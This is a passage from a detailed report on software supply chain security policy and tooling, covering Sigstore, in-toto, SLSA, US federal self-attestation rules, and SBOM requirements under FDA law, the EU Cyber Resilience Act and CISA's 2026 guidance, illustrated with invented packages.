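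| Amend the federal purchasing regulation | FAR Council, which writes it | None | Waiting for the proposed terms |

NIST and NTIA produced their documents quickly. NTIA opened its request for comments on 2 June and closed it on 17 June (NTIA, 2021), partly because it had three years of material to draw on. The work slowed where the government would have to impose requirements on suppliers. Under the order, agencies would remove products that broke the new rules from their standing contracts only after the FAR Council had changed the regulation. The government took up this unfinished part in the purchasing memoranda that began in 2022.

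### Ready-made designs and a reason to choose one

The order was plainly a reaction to SolarWinds. The law firm Akin Gump's analysis, *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Overhaul Software Supply Chain*, notes that the White House presented it that way, but also places it in a series of earlier federal rules on technology suppliers. The technical ideas also predated the order. Google had been checking provenance on its own servers for more than eight years, and in-toto released its first major version on 19 November 2020, 24 days before FireEye disclosed the SolarWinds attack.

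The government had funded in-toto's development with $2.2 million in grants. Justin Cappos, who led the project, told ProPublica in February 2021 that no agency had ever asked about it. Beverly said people often need an event like SolarWinds before they adopt such technology. In the same article, three months before the executive order, Senator Ron Wyden called on the government to require the best available protection from every contractor.

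An attack was not enough by itself to prompt such an order. The tampered CCleaner of 2017 was downloaded many times more than the altered Orion, but no comparable order followed. SolarWinds was different because the victims included the US government, which was also a large enough customer to set conditions for its suppliers.

Three weeks after the executive order, NIST held a workshop that drew more than 1,400 participants and 150 position papers. In one paper, Brewer proposed SLSA, which Google was about to launch, as a public framework based on Google's internal system. In another, the Linux Foundation offered Sigstore and its work on reproducible builds. Both papers used SolarWinds as an example.

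The SolarWinds attack seems to have determined when the government acted, but the choice of remedy seems to have depended more on how developed each proposal was than on how well it fitted the attack. An SBOM would not have exposed the back door, because the attackers had altered one of SolarWinds' own components and its entry in the SBOM would have looked the same. Section 4 of the order does not mention reproducible builds, which Wheeler considered the strongest defence. *It's like flossing your teeth* (2023), a study of such builds, describes SolarWinds as a "tipping point" for awareness, but adds that much of the industry thought reproducible builds were out of reach for most projects. SBOMs were easier to demand, since NTIA's process had already produced documents on them and three formats were in use.

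Log4Shell came seven months after the SBOM requirement, so it cannot have caused it, but it gave officials a concrete case for a policy they had already adopted. On 13 January 2022 the White House brought together companies, open-source foundations and federal agencies to discuss how to prevent and find flaws in open-source code and distribute fixes faster. The Linux Foundation (2022) attended with OpenSSF and again presented its existing projects. Neither incident had yet obliged a supplier to sign anything. Researchers later used registry data to test whether volunteer maintainers signed more packages after the incidents.

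## 2021 to 2023: Sigstore, SLSA and the foundations that ran them

Between 2019 and 2023, three projects took over much of the work that had kept volunteers from publishing signed build records. Sigstore issued short-lived keys through a free public service, in-toto's new attestation format gave every kind of claim the same outer structure, and SLSA set out what a build platform must do before anyone should trust its provenance. All three began at companies or universities and later moved to foundations.

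### Signing with a key that lasts minutes

Santiago Torres-Arias, one of in-toto's designers, recalls in a Purdue University article that around 2019 he suggested a public "paper trail" for the software supply chain to Luke Hinds of Red Hat. Hinds returned a couple of months later with a prototype. It became Sigstore, which replaces the signer's long-lived key with an ordinary login.

When tidetable's release workflow signs the attestation for version 2.4.0, it goes through the steps that Sigstore's *Threat Model* and Sigstore's *Security model* describe:

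1. The workflow asks GitHub for an identity token, a short-lived digital statement that this is the release workflow of harbourtools/tidetable. A person signing by hand would log in with a Google or GitHub account instead.
2. The workflow creates a pair of keys in memory and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate, which ties the public key to the workflow's identity for a few minutes. It also publishes the certificate in a public log.
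4. The workflow signs the attestation with the private key and then discards the key.
5. The workflow sends the digest, signature and certificate to Rekor, a second public log, which records them and returns a signed timestamp.

The next day, the programmer at the port authority downloads the file. Her verifier confirms that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the certificate names harbourtools/tidetable and appears in Fulcio's log, and that the signature matches. The certificate has expired by then, and expired keys had been a common reason for PGP signatures to fail. This signature still passes because Rekor's timestamp shows that the workflow signed while the certificate was valid. If a thief somehow copied the private key and used it an hour later, the timestamp would fall outside the valid period and the verifier would reject the signature.

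Nobody has to search a keyserver, because the certificate travels with the signature, but the programmer still has to know which identity to expect.

### What users must trust, and what everyone can see

PyPI describes keyless signing as a trade-off between usability and trust. A Sigstore user trusts several services, each of which could cause a different kind of damage, while a PGP user trusts the owner of a key.

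| Step | Users must trust | An attacker in control of it could | What the public can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Login | The signer's account and the login provider | Sign as that account or, with control of the provider, as any of its users | Nothing yet |
| Certificate | Fulcio | Sign as anyone | The signer's identity |
| Log entry | Rekor | Make a late signature look timely, or deny that a real one exists | The digest, signature, certificate and time |
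| Verification | The trust root, which distributes Sigstore's own keys | Impersonate every Sigstore service | Nothing more |

Sigstore protects the trust root with The Update Framework, the system Datadog had used to deliver its in-toto keys. Five people from different companies and universities hold the root keys offline. Under Sigstore's recommended arrangement, three of the five must sign any change to the main keys, so no single company can quietly take over the service.

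The logs make a false signature hard to hide, though they do not prevent one. Suppose an attacker gets into the GitHub account of tidetable's maintainer and signs a malicious file by hand. Fulcio issues a certificate because the login is valid. Verifiers reject any certificate that is missing from Fulcio's log, so the attacker has to leave a public entry under the maintainer's name. She can find the entry by checking the log, but Fulcio does not check it for her. Sigstore warns that misbehaviour by its own services may also go unnoticed if no outsider monitors the logs.

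Monitors also check that the logs keep their old entries. Rekor regularly signs a digest computed from all its entries. If an operator later removed or changed one, the digest would no longer fit the history that a monitor had saved. Monitors compare their records with each other too, in case the log shows different histories to different people.

Sigstore's public log can expose information that signers want to keep private. In a blog post on privacy, Sigstore showed that a search for one developer's email address returned over 100 matching entries. The address goes into the certificate even if the developer has hidden it on GitHub. A workflow's certificate contains the name of the workflow instead, so tidetable's maintainer can keep her address out of the log by letting the build platform sign. Outsiders can also see how often a company signs. They can't read a private file's contents from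 its digest, but they can confirm a guess about which file the company signed by computing the digest of a likely candidate.

A company can run its own private copy of Sigstore, or sign with a conventional key and publish only the public key. Running a private copy takes a lot of work, and outside monitors don't watch its log. With a conventional key, the company must again store and distribute keys itself.

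### One container for many claims

in-toto's original records made sense only alongside the project owner's own layout. The newer attestation format needs no layout, because the predicate type tells the verifier how to read the claim, so the same container can hold many kinds of claim. Here are four attestations about the same tidetable file, each from a different signer:

```
subject of all four: tidetable-2.4.0.tar.gz, sha256: 7c1e...d09a

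signer             type of predicate         claim
GitHub Actions     SLSA build provenance     built from commit 4b8f21c
scanning company   vulnerability scan        no known flaws found
release workflow   SPDX                      list of components
port authority     verification summary      passed, SLSA Build Level 3
```

The same code can check the signature and digest of all four, and only the last part of the check differs. The port authority's security team can examine the provenance once and sign a verification summary, and its servers then need to check only that summary.

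SLSA calls in-toto the "unopinionated layer" and itself the "opinionated layer", which specifies what information the in-toto container must hold. It recommends in-toto's format but accepts others that carry equivalent information. Ready-made tools probably did as much as this recommendation to make the format common. The in-toto libraries for Go, Java and Rust could all produce SLSA provenance, and cosign, Sigstore's command-line program, used them. So did a generator for GitHub and a plug-in for the Jenkins build system. Developers who chose one of these tools got the in-toto format without having to choose it separately.

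The shared format did not make all claims comparable. For example, SLSA's later rules for source code let each code-hosting platform design its own detailed records, so a consumer who wants more than the standard summary has to learn each platform's design.

### SLSA's first four levels

Google's proposal for SLSA became a public draft, version 0.1, in 2021. It graded software on a single scale from 1 to 4. SLSA's *Security levels* explains the purpose of each level, and *Requirements* lists what software needed to reach it.

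| Level | Main additions | Total requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A script runs the whole build and produces provenance, which can be unsigned | 2 |
| 2 | Version control, and a hosted build service that generates and signs the provenance | 6 |
| 3 | Verified identities in the source history, isolated builds, and provenance that the service's users cannot falsify | 12 |
| 4 | Two-person review of every change, hermetic builds, complete dependency lists, and limits on administrators' access | 20 |

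A hermetic build declares every input in advance and runs without a network connection, so it cannot fetch anything that the provenance leaves out. SLSA described Level 4 as an ideal that could take years to reach.

The requirements fell into four areas: source code, builds, provenance, and the security of the systems involved. A project had to meet a level's requirements in all four areas before it could claim that level. If tidetable had used a build platform good enough for level 3, but its maintainer had never turned on two-step login for her code repository, the package would have stayed at level 2. Because she worked alone, it could not have reached level 4 on any platform.

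Implementers had other complaints. The draft divided a build's inputs into fixed categories such as "source", "build config" and "entry point", and many build platforms did not fit them. It described the rules for provenance twice, in different words. It explained how to produce provenance but not how to verify it.

### Version 1.0 keeps only the build

SLSA 1.0 came out in April 2023. It divided supply chain security into tracks, each with its own levels, so that a weakness in one area would no longer hide progress in another. Only the Build track was ready. Its levels were defined as follows, with each including the requirements of the one before.

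| Level | Requirements | Protects against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build L1 | The producer follows a consistent build process and distributes provenance that identifies the artifact by digest and describes the platform, process and main inputs | Mistakes |
| Build L2 | The build runs on a hosted platform, not on somebody's own computer, and the platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
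| Build L3 | The platform prevents builds from influencing one another, even within one project, and keeps the signing key away from the build steps that users write | Tampering during the build |

Provenance at L1 can be unsigned and is, in the specification's words, "trivial to bypass or forge". The maintainer could produce it on her laptop. It would still help her notice if she had released the package from the wrong commit.

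At L2 a thief with her upload password can no longer pass off his own file as a normal release, provided that somebody checks. But L2 sets no minimum strength for the barrier between the build and the signer. If tidetable's build downloads a malicious tool, that tool might be able to reach the signing key and sign a false record. L3 requires the platform to prevent this. The platform must also start every build in a fresh environment and make sure that one build cannot plant false files in a cache that another build uses. (After the attack on TanStack, people disagreed about which of these levels its packages had really met.)

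L3 is also limited to making a well-intentioned build run securely, and it does not stop a maintainer from writing a careless build script. Consumers also need a way to know whether a platform meets the level it claims. The 2021 draft envisioned auditors accrediting platforms. Version 1.0 called for regular certification and supplied questions for assessing a platform, but one of its examples was a small team whose platform was self-certified.

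### Whether the narrower version was weaker

The SLSA project called version 1.0 "less ambitious" than the draft. Version 1.0 dropped the source requirements, hermetic builds and most of the rules for administrators. Larry Maccherone, quoted in a blog post by the security company ReversingLabs, thought some of these would probably have to return if SLSA was to remain broadly relevant, but he considered the restructuring a net improvement.

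Version 1.0 of SLSA did not require a second reviewer at any level, although its own list of past attacks included one that a second reviewer could have caught, according to SLSA. In that attack, a contractor at SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, committed code that redirected money to himself. The new numbering could also confuse people, because a package at level 3 in 2021 had met rules about its source code, while a package at Build L3 in 2023 might not have.

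The working group dropped the requirements because it expected to make major changes to them, and a company that had built its systems around them would have had to start again. The group preferred to publish a small part that would not change and finish the rest later.

That was probably the right choice. The 2021 draft was more ambitious but unfinished. One level 4 requirement was that systems meet a security standard listed as "TBD". Much of the rest was beyond most projects. *Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework for Software Supply Chain* (Tamanna, Fahl and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 survey in which over half of the participants found certain practices, such as hermetic builds, difficult. Version 1.0 also gave consumers their first instructions for checking provenance, without which the higher levels would have protected few people.

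The price was a long wait. SLSA (2025) announced the Source track in November 2025, as part of version 1.2 and 31 months after version 1.0. SLSA described it as a more thorough treatment of the requirements that the first draft had only touched on. According to SLSA's *Source*, it has four levels:

- Source L1: the organisation keeps its code in a version control system.
- Source L2: the history of each branch is continuous and permanent, and the hosting platform issues an attestation for every new version of the code, recording who changed what and when.
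- Source L3: the platform continuously enforces the organisation's own technical rules, such as a rule that code must pass its tests, and records that it did.
- Source L4: two trusted people agree to every change on protected branches, including any edits made during the review.

A project that switches off a rule for a week breaks its record and has to start counting again from a new version. Organisations may exempt trusted robots, such as a program that updates dependencies, from review. Tidetable's maintainer still cannot reach Source L4 alone, but this no longer affects her Build level. In late 2026 SLSA was also drafting tracks for the computers that run builds and for the outside code a project takes in.

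### Who owned the projects, and who paid

Google, Red Hat and the universities handed control of the projects they had started to two foundations. SLSA and Sigstore went to OpenSSF, and in-toto went to the CNCF. Both organisations are part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit with more than 3,000 members.

Neutral ownership mattered most for Sigstore, because whoever controls its root keys can sign as anybody. Few companies would let a competitor hold that power over their releases. A member of one company's senior management, whom Kalu and colleagues interviewed in 2023 or 2024, said that the company would sooner trust a CNCF project than one run by independent developers. (The interviewee was explaining the choice of Sigstore, which in fact belongs to OpenSSF, so the general idea of a foundation may have counted for more than the particular one.)

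Foundations also let companies share the cost of running these services. OpenSSF's *Sigstore Announces General Availability at SigstoreCon* (2022) announced in October that Sigstore's service was ready for production use. The operators promised staff on call at all hours and aimed for 99.5% availability, which allows nearly two days of downtime a year. Sponsors including Google, Red Hat, GitHub and Chainguard, a company led by one of Sigstore's founders, supplied the resources. Volunteers could now use, for free, the kind of infrastructure that Datadog had needed to build for itself.

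Use of Sigstore grew quickly. The research paper *Sigstore* counted 2.2 million signatures in 2022, and OpenSSF reported over 4 million that October. Python and Kubernetes, the widely used system for running containers, were signing their releases with Sigstore, and npm was working on an integration. The signature totals do not show how many projects were signing or whether anybody verified the signatures.

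The US government brought the parties together but did not run the services. After the White House meeting of January 2022, OpenSSF and the Linux Foundation presented a ten-point plan at a second meeting in Washington that May. They estimated its cost at about $150 million over two years, and a group of large technology companies pledged about $30 million. Chainguard's *7 reasons you should plan to adopt Sigstore in 2023* reports that one goal was for 50 of the top 200 open-source projects to adopt signing with Sigstore.

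in-toto took a slower route. It graduated in April 2025, which is the CNCF's highest grade of maturity and came almost six years after the researchers had published their design.

### What practitioners did with the new tools

Tamanna and colleagues looked for obstacles to SLSA in the places where developers complain. They collected 1,523 discussions that mentioned SLSA from 233 projects on GitHub, dated June 2021 to September 2023. A topic-modelling program sorted them into groups, and the researchers then read 179 by hand. The groups add up to these four obstacles:

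| Obstacle | Discussions | Typical problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complex implementation | 901 | Tools failed silently or did not suit the project's build |
| Unclear communication | 357 | Words such as "hosted" and "non-falsifiable" confused people |
| Limited feasibility | 219 | Nobody knew where to store attestations, or a project had no second reviewer |
| Unclear relevance | 46 | Developers could not tell which attacks SLSA would stop |

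The counts are rough because they come from the program's sorting, not the researchers' reading. Nearly all the projects had also tried SLSA's tools or belonged to SLSA itself. Developers who saw no point in SLSA would not have opened a discussion there, so the study probably understates the last obstacle. Only 19 discussions fell into the group about two-person review, but they raised the problem that many projects have a single maintainer, which better software cannot solve. One suggestion was for such maintainers to pair up and review each other's code.

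The best evidence for companies comes from *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (Kalu, Singla and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 18 experienced security practitioners at 13 organisations. All 18 said that their teams signed finished products, and 14 said that they signed the output of builds. Verification was much rarer, with two people, both at the same organisation, reporting that they checked the build's signature before deployment and three that they checked signatures on outside components. One engineer said of a team that signed its code changes: "If somebody stopped signing their commits, I don't think much would really happen."

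The researchers started with organisers of a CNCF conference and then recruited through their contacts. Most of the interviewees worked on security products or in security teams, so they had more reason than most to care about signatures. Since even they seldom verified them, ordinary companies were unlikely to do better. Some interviewees explained that they scanned components for flaws or rebuilt them from source instead, and that signing open-source code does not make a stranger trustworthy.

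*Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined how well Sigstore worked in practice, using interviews with 17 practitioners at 13 companies. Thirteen of the practitioners said their organisation used it. The two papers almost certainly draw on the same interviews, since the job descriptions and coding statistics nearly all match, so they should not count as independent evidence. One of the researchers, Torres-Arias, sat on Sigstore's steering committee, though the team kept the member with ties to signing tools out of the interviews and analysis.

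Eight of the 17 praised Sigstore's ease of use, and six had worked in organisations that used no signing tool before it. Most complaints came from companies with large or secretive operations. Some hit limits on how many signatures the free service would accept. Five of the six people with concerns about Rekor mentioned privacy, and one said companies "have to be careful who it's transparent to". Others worked on networks with no internet connection, so they could not consult the log. Only two had set up a private copy.

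Hardly anyone mentioned monitoring the logs. This is more serious than the complaints, because Sigstore relies on monitoring to expose a stolen account or a dishonest certificate authority. A company that signs with Sigstore but never checks the logs for its own name has solved its key-management problem, but it may not notice when somebody else signs as the company.

The interviews give mixed evidence on whether attacks and rules made companies sign. In the paper on industry signing, Kalu and colleagues concluded that neither major incidents such as SolarWinds nor new standards and regulations seemed to have much effect. In the paper on Sigstore, however, four interviewees said that security standards or rules such as Executive Order 14028 had influenced their organisation's choice of it. One recalled that "once the requirements are set, then it just sped up the process". Both findings can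 be true if most of these companies already signed their products and the rules mainly affected which tool they used. The interviews would then understate the effect of official pressure, because security specialists are the people least likely to need a government to tell them to sign.

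## 2022 to 2026: government purchasing rules and SBOM laws

From September 2022, the US government required its software suppliers to promise that they followed secure development practices. It dropped the requirement in January 2026 without setting up a central check on whether the promises were true. Congress required SBOMs for new medical devices, and the EU passed a law that will require them for most software and connected hardware from December 2027. None of these rules requires signed provenance for a file.

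### A condition of sale for federal suppliers

The US rule was based on the Secure Software Development Framework, which NIST had published in February 2022 under the 2021 executive order. The framework lists practices for preparing an organisation, protecting its code, producing secure software and responding to vulnerabilities, but lets companies decide how to carry them out. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the White House, made part of the framework a condition of selling software to them.

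| Date | Step | Effect on suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 September 2022 | OMB memorandum M-22-18 | Must promise to follow NIST's practices before agencies use their software |
| 9 June 2023 | OMB memorandum M-23-16 | Get more time, and some products become exempt |
| 11 March 2024 | CISA's self-attestation form | Have a standard document to sign |
| 16 January 2025 | President Biden's order | Would have to back up the promise with evidence |
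| 6 June 2025 | President Trump's order | No longer face that extra demand |
| 23 January 2026 | OMB memorandum M-26-05 | Sign the form only if an agency asks for it |

As OMB's director, Young (2022) set out the original rule in *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain*. It covered software developed after the rule took effect, and older software once a major new version appeared. Agencies could also ask for an SBOM or other evidence but did not have to. This was weaker than the 2021 order, which listed an SBOM for each product among the topics for NIST's guidance.

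According to Crowell & Moring's *Softening the Blow*, agencies originally had until 12 June 2023 to collect promises for critical software and until 14 September for everything else. But CISA had not finished the standard form. Three days before the first deadline, Young's *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (2023) moved the deadlines to three months after the form's approval for critical software and six months after it for the rest. CISA and OMB released the form in March 2024 (CISA, *Secure Software Development Attestation Form*, 2024). On 31 May, shortly before the new deadline for critical software, the Department of Commerce signed its *Procurement Memorandum 2024-08* (2024) on collecting the forms.

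The 2023 memorandum also limited who had to sign. Agencies did not need forms for free products such as web browsers, because users cannot negotiate with the producer. They also did not need forms from the makers of components inside a product they bought. Young reasoned that the producer of the finished product was in the best position to make it secure. If a federal supplier built tidetable into its product, the supplier would sign a form and tidetable's maintainer would not have to.

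### What the officer signed

The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to sign the form. According to CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024), that person attested, to the best of their knowledge, that the company consistently did the following:

- developed and built its software in secure environments, with measures such as multi-factor login and monitoring
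- made a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy
- maintained provenance for its own code and for third-party components "to the greatest extent feasible"
- checked for vulnerabilities before each release, and ran a programme for receiving reports of them

Deliberately false answers could be a crime. If a company submitted an assessment by an approved outside assessor, nobody had to sign. CISA estimated that each response would take 3 hours and 20 minutes.

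A company that could not attest to one of the practices had to name the practice, explain how it was reducing the risk and submit a plan to adopt it. If the agency found this satisfactory, it could keep using the software while it asked OMB for an extension. The agency had to stop using the software if the plan was unsatisfactory or if it did not ask OMB for an extension.

Suppose Quayside, the invented maker of the berth-planning program berthplan, sold a new version to the US Coast Guard in 2024. In simplified form, its attestation might have looked like this:

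```
type           individual product
product        berthplan
version        6.0
release date   2024-04-15
practice 3     company maintains provenance for internal code
               and third-party components, as far as feasible
signed         chief executive, Quayside Software
```

The form's third practice came closest to build provenance. Quayside had to say that it kept such records, but it did not have to sign them, show them to the Coast Guard or link them to the delivered file. The form also covered later versions until Quayside gave notice that its practices had changed, so a tampered version 6.1 could have arrived with a valid form that the chief executive had signed honestly.

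M-22-18 allowed agencies to demand other evidence, such as the output of tools that check the integrity of source code, when they considered it necessary. Signed build provenance would probably have qualified, but each agency would have had to think of asking for it, write it into the contract and find somebody to verify it.

### The checks that never started

President Biden tried to add a check four days before he left office. His order, as printed in the Federal Register (2025), complained that some suppliers committed to good practices and then left well-known flaws unfixed. It set out this process:

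1. Suppliers would send CISA machine-readable attestations, evidence to support them and a list of their federal customers.
2. CISA would check that every form was complete and continuously test a sample against the evidence.
3. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would publish the results, naming the supplier and the software version.
4. The Director could refer failures to the Attorney General.

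Even in machine-readable form, these attestations would still have described a company's practices. The order required CISA to study new ways of generating and verifying them and to provide a common format. CISA might have chosen a format like in-toto's, but the order did not mention digests. The process also depended on the FAR Council changing the federal purchasing regulation, which had been pending since 2021.

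President Trump's June 2025 order, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), deleted all four steps. It kept the planned update of NIST's framework but left out the instructions for incorporating that update into the form. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* pointed out that the cancelled steps would have extended a process that was not fully in place. The 2021 order and OMB's memoranda remained in force, so agencies had to keep collecting forms for another seven months.

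### OMB's case against the form

In January 2026, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) cancelled both earlier memoranda. Vought, OMB's new director, called their requirements "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also argued that the requirements had kept agencies from developing ones suited to their own risks and had not accounted for insecure hardware.

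Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and set their own policies for judging it. They may keep using the form, and they may write contracts that require vendors to provide a current SBOM on request. For a cloud service, the SBOM should describe the software that is running. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes the result as a shift from uniform requirements to agency-specific ones, with unclear effects on security.

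SAFECode, a software industry association, disagreed, saying the form was not "especially burdensome" because any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already. It was concerned instead that the form covered only part of NIST's framework. SAFECode also valued the uniformity, since a supplier could sign one form for the whole government and agencies got a common baseline without using their few software experts to write one. If each agency now writes its own requirements, suppliers will have to prepare a separate package for each.

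OMB and SAFECode may have had different companies in mind. CISA's estimate of 3 hours and 20 minutes covers the paperwork but not the cost of building a security programme, which a small supplier might have had to start from nothing. OMB gave no figures for either, and no example of better security work that the form had displaced. But SAFECode's defence also weakens the case for the form, because if well-run companies could sign without changing anything, the form can only have improved security at weaker ones, and nobody was systematically checking whether those companies had told the truth.

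### SBOMs by law: medical devices and the Cyber Resilience Act

Congress gave SBOMs a firmer legal basis in the medical device industry. A December 2022 law requires companies to include an SBOM when they apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new device with software and an internet connection. The SBOM must cover commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. Since October 2023 the FDA has been able to refuse to accept applications that lack one.

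The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, is much broader. It applies to most products that contain software and can connect to a device or network. Its duties depend on who develops or supplies the software.

| Who | Example | Main duties | Highest fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer | Quayside, which sells berthplan | Secure design, SBOM, security updates, incident reports | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
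| Open-source steward | A foundation that gives lasting support to a package used in commercial products | A documented security policy, cooperation with authorities, some incident reports | None |
| Volunteer | Tidetable's maintainer, who earns nothing from it | None | None |

The SBOM must be machine-readable and cover at least the product's top-level dependencies. The manufacturer must include it in the product's technical file and keep that file for at least ten years (EUR-Lex). Authorities can demand the SBOM if they need it to check compliance, but customers have no right to see it. Authorities can also collect SBOMs from many manufacturers to measure how much Europe depends on particular components.

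This makes the Act less useful in an emergency like Log4Shell than it first appears. The port authority found Log4j by searching berthplan's SBOM, but under the Act Quayside could refuse to share that list. Even if Quayside shared it, the list could stop at reportkit and still meet the EU minimum. The Act relies instead on Quayside to find and fix the problem. Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities in their products, including flaws in components that other people wrote, for a support period that is normally at least five years.

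The Act therefore affects open-source projects indirectly. Before Quayside builds tidetable into a product, it must take reasonable care that the package won't weaken the product's security. If Quayside later finds a flaw in tidetable, it must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. Provenance could help Quayside show that it took care, but the Act does not require provenance. The Act also allows the European Commission to set up voluntary "security attestation" programmes for open-source software. These would assess whether a project meets the Act's security requirements, so the attestation would be more like a certificate than a signed build record.

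For most products, the manufacturer also judges its own compliance. It signs a declaration that identifies the product by name and type, much as the American form did, and issues it on its "sole responsibility". Firewalls and some other sensitive products need an outside assessment. The main difference from the American form is that authorities can ask for the evidence behind any declaration, and a manufacturer that breaks the rules may have to recall the product as well as pay a fine.

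Most of this applies only from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the deadlines. A manufacturer must send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month after the second notice. Eight days before the duty began, Brombach (2026) wrote in *CRA Reporting* that the reporting website was not yet available. It was running by 14 September, according to Markovic (2026) in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*.

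An attack like the one on SolarWinds would fall under this duty, because the Act counts an incident as severe if it puts malicious code into a product or its users' systems. The manufacturer would have to warn its national response team and ENISA within a day of learning of the attack. But SolarWinds learned of its attack about nine months after customers first received the back door in Orion.

### A better SBOM that nobody has to provide

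CISA's revised minimum elements, published on 29 July 2026, describe a more useful SBOM than the EU minimum. CISA issued them with 17 other bodies, including the US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from 13 other countries, among them Germany, France, Japan and India. They added ten elements to the 2021 list:

- for the SBOM itself: the author's signature, the SBOM's own version number, the name and version of its data format, the name and version of the tool that made it, and the stage of development at which the author generated it
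- for each component: a digest, the algorithm used to compute it, and the licence

A new SBOM for berthplan, without the fields that already existed in 2021, might begin like this:

```
signature      Quayside Software
SBOM version   1
format         CycloneDX 1.6
tool           listmaker 4.2
generated      during build

component      digest                  licence
berthplan      sha256: 91ac...4e07     proprietary
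reportkit      sha256: 5d30...b8f2     proprietary
log4j-core     unknown                 Apache-2.0
```

This is close to an attestation because the signature ties the list to Quayside and the digest of berthplan ties it to one particular file. The digest of log4j-core is unknown because Quayside received the library inside reportkit and never had it as a separate file. SBOM authors must now distinguish unknown details from withheld ones, and a customer may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential details.

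The list must also go deeper than in 2021 and include everything in the product, down to the dependencies of dependencies. CISA wants customers to be able to conclude that a new flaw does not affect a product if the flawed component is not in its SBOM.

A signature cannot justify that conclusion, because if Quayside's tool misses log4j-core, Quayside will sign a list without it and the signature will still be valid. CISA put accuracy and completeness outside the scope of the minimum elements, and suggested that customers could analyse the finished program to look for components missing from the list.

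Tools do make such mistakes. In *Challenges of Producing Software Bill of Materials for Java* (2023), Balliu and colleagues ran six SBOM tools on 26 open-source Java projects and found that different tools produced different lists for the same project. Java projects should be among the easier cases, because they usually declare their dependencies in a standard file. One reason for the differences is that tools examine different things. A tool that reads the source code's list of dependencies may include a library that never reaches the finished product, while one that examines the finished file may fail to recognise a library that the build has renamed or merged. The new field for the stage of development will help readers interpret such differences, but it won't help them determine which list is right. CISA says that tools have improved greatly since 2021.

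CISA says the minimum elements "do not create new requirements". An American supplier has to follow them only if a customer puts them in a contract, and since January 2026 each federal agency has decided whether to do so. They could become binding in Europe because the Cyber Resilience Act allows the European Commission to specify what an SBOM must contain. One of the Commission's departments contributed to the document but said that the text does not interpret EU law.

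### Which rules changed what companies did

The medical device rule has the most direct effect, because the FDA sees every application before the product goes on sale. A company that had never made an SBOM had to start making one or stop selling new devices in the US. The rule does not guarantee that SBOMs are accurate or that hospitals search them.

There is weaker evidence that the self-attestation form changed how suppliers built software. No before-and-after comparison shows a change, and SAFECode's account suggests that established companies had little to change. The prospect of government rules may have mattered more than the form. Kalu and colleagues interviewed practitioners when agencies had collected few forms or none, and some already named such rules as an influence on their choice of Sigstore. A company that expects a buyer to ask for evidence may install signing tools early,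 but it has less reason to maintain them if the buyer never asks.

It is too early to judge the Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duty was less than three months old in early December 2026. In *Unaware and Uncertain*, a 2025 Linux Foundation survey, 62% of respondents knew little or nothing about the Act, and 46% of manufacturers said they relied passively on open-source projects for security fixes. That will be risky from December 2027, when manufacturers will be legally responsible for fixing their products even if the volunteer who wrote a faulty component never responds.

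Neither the American form nor the European law required maintainers of public packages to sign anything, because OMB exempted components and the EU exempted volunteers. Both had good reason, since volunteers facing paperwork or fines could stop publishing. But the exemptions meant that governments put almost no direct pressure on the people who publish most packages on npm and PyPI.

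## 2023 to 2025: package registries make attestations automatic

Between 2023 and 2025, PyPI and npm got thousands of volunteer projects to publish attestations without requiring it. Both registries introduced trusted publishing, which lets a build workflow upload a package without a stored password, and then made their publishing tools sign an attestation during the upload. As a result, maintainers who adopted trusted publishing only to avoid managing passwords also published attestations.

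### One identity for uploading and signing

Before 2023, tidetable's maintainer would have created an API token on PyPI, a long password for programs, and stored it in GitHub's settings for her release workflow to use. Trail of Bits, the security company that helped build the replacement, points out in *Trusted publishing* (2023) that any outside code the workflow ran could also read the token. A thief could then use it from any computer until somebody revoked it.

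With trusted publishing, the maintainer logs in to PyPI once and enters a few facts about her workflow, none of them secret:

```
owner          harbourtools
repository     tidetable
workflow       release.yml
environment    release (optional)
```

The environment is a GitHub setting that can make the workflow wait for chosen people to approve it. It is useful for projects where dozens of people can change the code but only a few should publish releases.

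When she labels version 2.4.0, the upload goes as follows, according to Trail of Bits and PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details*:

1. The workflow builds the file and asks GitHub for an identity token, a signed statement of which repository and workflow is running.
2. The workflow sends the identity token to PyPI.
3. PyPI verifies GitHub's signature and compares the statement with the facts the maintainer entered.
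4. If they match, PyPI returns an upload token that expires after 15 minutes and works only for projects that trust this workflow.
5. The workflow uploads the file with that token.

PyPI also stores the permanent ID number of the GitHub account. If harbourtools changed its name and a stranger registered the old name, the stranger's workflow would match every fact on the list except the ID number, so PyPI would reject it.

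Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, accepts the same kind of identity. The workflow can therefore obtain a signing certificate as well as an upload token, sign an attestation for the file, and send the file and attestation to PyPI. The maintainer doesn't have to create a key or fill in any new settings. PyPI's official tool signs a statement containing little more than the file's name and digest, because the certificate already names the repository, workflow and commit.

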